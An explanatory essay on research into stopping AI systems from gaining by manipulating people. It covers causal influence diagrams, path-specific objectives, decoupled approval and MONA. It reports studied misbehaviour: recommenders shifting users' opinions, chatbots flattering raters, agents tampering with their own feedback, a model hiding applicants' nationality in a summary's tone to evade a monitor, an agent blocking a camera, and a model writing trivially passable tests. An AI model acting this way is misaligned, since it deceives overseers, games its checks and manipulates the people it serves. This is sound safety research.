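Designers score a counterfactual oracle only on answers that nobody reads. They cannot do this with a news feed, which is useless unless people see the posts. But they can change how the feed is scored so that the changes it causes in its readers do not raise its score.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) analyses a program that tries to get as many clicks as possible by choosing which posts a social media user sees. The paper uses a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the program's decision, its score and everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. One arrow runs from the chosen posts to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to the clicks.

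The researchers prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something if and only if arrows lead from the decision through that thing to the score. Here the arrows lead from posts to the user's opinions to clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change those opinions.

Whether it really has one depends on the numbers. To find out, keep the program's best choice of posts, but suppose the user has the opinions that some other choice, $d$, would have given them. If $U$ is the score and $O_d$ stands for those opinions, the incentive exists when some $d$ changes the expected score:

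$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

If several choices of posts are equally good, this must be true of all of them.

An earlier version of the method, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), tested only whether the program would benefit from controlling something. By that test, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it cannot. The new test also requires that the program be able to affect the thing.

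Posts will always affect a user's opinions, so Carey and colleagues propose changing how the program is rewarded. Its reward would depend on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of on real clicks. This model is a preference predictor trained on answers the program has not influenced. The user's current opinions would no longer affect the reward, so the program would have no incentive to control them.

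### Cats and pandas

A reader of Armstrong and Gorman's *counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this proposal, gives an example. The program lines up five posts, and the user leaves the site the first time they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post. If they click on it, they become a panda enthusiast and click on every panda post after it.

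| Posts | Expected clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A program rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. If the user saw the panda posts but kept their original opinions, the expected clicks would fall from 2.00 to 0.66, so the program has an incentive to change those opinions. A program rewarded for the predicted clicks shows cats, and the site gets about half as many clicks as it would with pandas.

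The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts. People who have seen several panda posts usually click on nearly all the later ones, so a model trained on ordinary records would reward the program for turning people into enthusiasts. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that assumes posts don't affect each other, or training it on users who have each seen only one post. A reader may object that the assumption is false in practice, and that using one post per user makes 99% of the records unusable if each user normally sees 100 posts.

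### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to systems that make many decisions in a row. It divides the world into a delicate part, which the system should not use as a means to an end, and the rest. Something is delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, like a person's political views.

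The method calculates the score as though the system could not affect the delicate part. It cuts the arrows from the system's actions to the user's later preferences. It also cuts the indirect routes, such as those that run through how often the user visits the site. The other arrows remain, so the system can still gain by earning a user's loyalty with good recommendations. In outline, the score of an action $a$ is

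$$\text{Score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the preferences the user would have developed if the system had taken a default action $\bar a$ instead.

Nobody can observe this combination, because no user both sees the chosen posts and develops as if they had seen others. The researchers suggest three ways to estimate the missing preferences. Designers can simulate how the user would change under a default policy they trust, which is the most principled option but needs a good model of the user. They can also assume a rule for how preferences normally drift, or assume that preferences stay as they are, which is reasonable if they would have changed little. The counterfactual method described earlier for making a learning process uninfluenceable is a special case of this approach.

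In a small test, a simulated agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and gets 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and gets 1 point, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

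The researchers also reran Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. They changed the outer loop, which picks the best recommenders, to score each one as though it had not affected users' preferences. Preferences then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, and all three estimates worked about equally well. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate and users saw more of what they already liked.

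Drift did not stop under any method. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat.

### Decoupled approval

Path-specific objectives require a model of how the person would have changed. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for such a model by changing which action the person judges.

The system learns from approval, meaning a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term effects. At each step, it picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

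Suppose a chatbot gives honest and flattering replies equally often. The supervisor actually thinks honest replies deserve 6 points and flattering ones 4, but flattery puts the supervisor in such a good mood that they add 5 points to whatever they rate next.

| Reply | Real opinion | Average rating if they rate the reply they received | Average rating with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 8.5 |
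| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

With decoupled approval, the supervisor has just been flattered in half of their ratings of each reply. The good mood therefore raises both averages by 2.5 points, and the honest reply still leads by 2 points.

The general proof works the same way. Let $a$ be the action taken, $k$ the action rated, $\delta(k)$ the supervisor's real opinion of it and $c(a)$ the distortion. A common training method, policy gradients, adjusts the system's settings $\theta$ on average by an amount proportional to

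$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c(a))\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(k)$ is the probability of choosing $k$. The distortion separates from the rest because the system chose $a$ and $k$ independently. Its term is then zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the average of $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k)$ is therefore zero.

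Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the feedback. The system was supposed to collect apples, but it could also change its own feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score for apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector suspects tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
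| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback it cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows show results for policy gradients. With Q-learning, another training method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval and considering only one step at a time, before decoupling was added. The detector failed because it missed the small steps in which the system learned to move the blocks.

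No people took part in the experiment. A program that had learned the task with secure feedback gave the ratings, so the results show that the method can protect a measuring device but don't show that it can protect a person's opinions.

The proof also assumes that the distortion affects all ratings equally. A good mood might do that, but persuasion usually doesn't. Suppose that flattery adds 5 points only to the supervisor's ratings of flattering replies, perhaps because it has convinced them that flattery is kind. If the chatbot flatters them a fraction $p$ of the time, flattering replies get an average of $4 + 5p$ points, which is more than 6 once $p$ exceeds 40%. Training then makes flattery more common, but it still reduces flattery if $p$ starts below 40%. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if the system rarely takes them.

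Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, since they have to judge something that did not happen.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the judgement on the action the system takes but stop later rewards from reinforcing it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $t$ with its own reward $r_t$ and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with its own reward and an overseer's estimate, $A_t$, of how useful it will be later:

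$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

In the panda example, the first panda post has a 40% chance of a click, compared with 50% for a cat post. Ordinary training can still favor the panda post because it also counts later clicks from a user who has become a panda enthusiast. MONA counts that benefit only if the overseer thinks turning people into panda enthusiasts is worth extra points. If the user comes to love pandas on their own, a MONA system can start showing them pandas, because it uses their current reactions.

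The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as separate tests showed.
- **Loan applications.** A language model summarised each application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, which predicted the right answer perfectly in this invented data. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.
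- **Camera.** An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera that watched the hole and push in two.

The protection depends on how the overseer estimates an action's usefulness. In the loan setting, the researchers also tried having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and using its result as the estimate. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that revealed nationality led to better results. A preference predictor could cause the same problem if it estimated usefulness by predicting how the person will feel after the whole conversation, because that prediction would include the effect of any persuasion along the way.

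Daniel Filan raises a related problem in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). An overseer who foresees a good-looking outcome, but not the bad way the system will bring it about, will approve the first step towards it. Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, agrees this can happen but thinks it unlikely with an ordinary human overseer. He finds it more plausible if the estimate comes from a prediction market, since some traders may foresee the high reward without caring how it comes about.

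MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give flattery as an example. Lindner notes that RLHF is already close to MONA, because it usually trains a chatbot on single replies, and it still produces flattery. This is a serious limit for value questions, because one persuasive message can change someone's mind.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with an overseer's estimate that was itself a learned prediction. In the original published data for the camera setting, a neural network cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best version also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and may not have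 learned enough to cheat. So it remains unclear whether MONA works with a learned model of approval, which most developers would have to use.

### Influence without an incentive

Suppose the user's chance of clicking on the first panda post were 51% instead of 40%. Using the user's original opinions, the program would predict 1.00 clicks for pandas and 0.97 for cats, so it would show pandas, and the user would be as likely to become an enthusiast as under the old objective. The new score removes the reward for changing opinions, but the posts that score best may change them anyway. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give a more worrying case, in which the posts that best fit a person's current views also radicalise that person. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove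 this.

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the problem can be worse than an occasional accident. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has a flashy, expensive sword. The player loses, decides the sword was the reason and buys one. The designers could ignore this change of opinion by scoring the matching program on the purchases predicted from the player's original opinion of the swords. But a match also teaches the player about the game, which affects purchases too. If knowledge and opinions tend to change together, the program can learn to act as though it were manipulating the opinions on purpose.

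One of Carey's co-authors replied that removing the incentive does not make opinions safe from influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, uses the name "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that the term covers only control as a means to a better score.

Designers could also stop the program from gaining through the player's knowledge. The reader who proposed the panda example points out that each such restriction makes the program worse at its job. With enough of them, it might do no better than choosing opponents at random.

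### When the model of the person goes out of date

Suppose the user visits a zoo and comes to love pandas without any influence from the program. They would now click on all five panda posts, but a program that relies on their original opinions keeps showing cats and gets 0.97 clicks.

Updating the model fixes this, but the incentive can return if the new data include clicks from people the program has already influenced, as with the monthly retraining described earlier. Developers could update the model using only data from people shown randomly chosen posts, but those people would get worse recommendations, and even random posts can change opinions.

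Path-specific objectives can be reset to the person's current preferences at each decision. The system then adapts as the person changes, but it can also benefit from its own accidents. In a version of the ice cream test, the agent acted at random 10% of the time and sometimes pushed the person into the river by mistake. It then took the short path, which raised its average score from 1 point to 1.43. Similarly, a feed that had accidentally made someone believe a conspiracy theory would then choose content to suit that belief.

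### Indifference to harm

Rewarding a program for clicks ordinarily discourages some kinds of harm, because miserable users may leave. Ignoring the program's effect on the person also removes this incentive to avoid harm.

Suppose a user stops browsing at the first post they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post and a 51% chance of clicking on a first diet post, but reading that diet post makes them so anxious that their chance of clicking on each later one falls to 20%. Five cat posts would get 0.97 clicks on average and five diet posts would get 0.64, so a program rewarded for real clicks would choose the cat posts. A program rewarded for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions would choose the diet posts, because that prediction leaves out the anxiety and comes to 1.00. It would get fewer real clicks and make the user more anxious.

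The designers could remove diet posts from the selection, but only if they already know that these posts are harmful. They could also measure anxiety and penalise the program for causing it, much as Carroll and colleagues penalise shifts in preferences. This is reasonable for anxiety, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. But if the designers penalised changes in political or moral views, they would again have to decide which changes are acceptable, a decision they had hoped to avoid by ignoring the changes.
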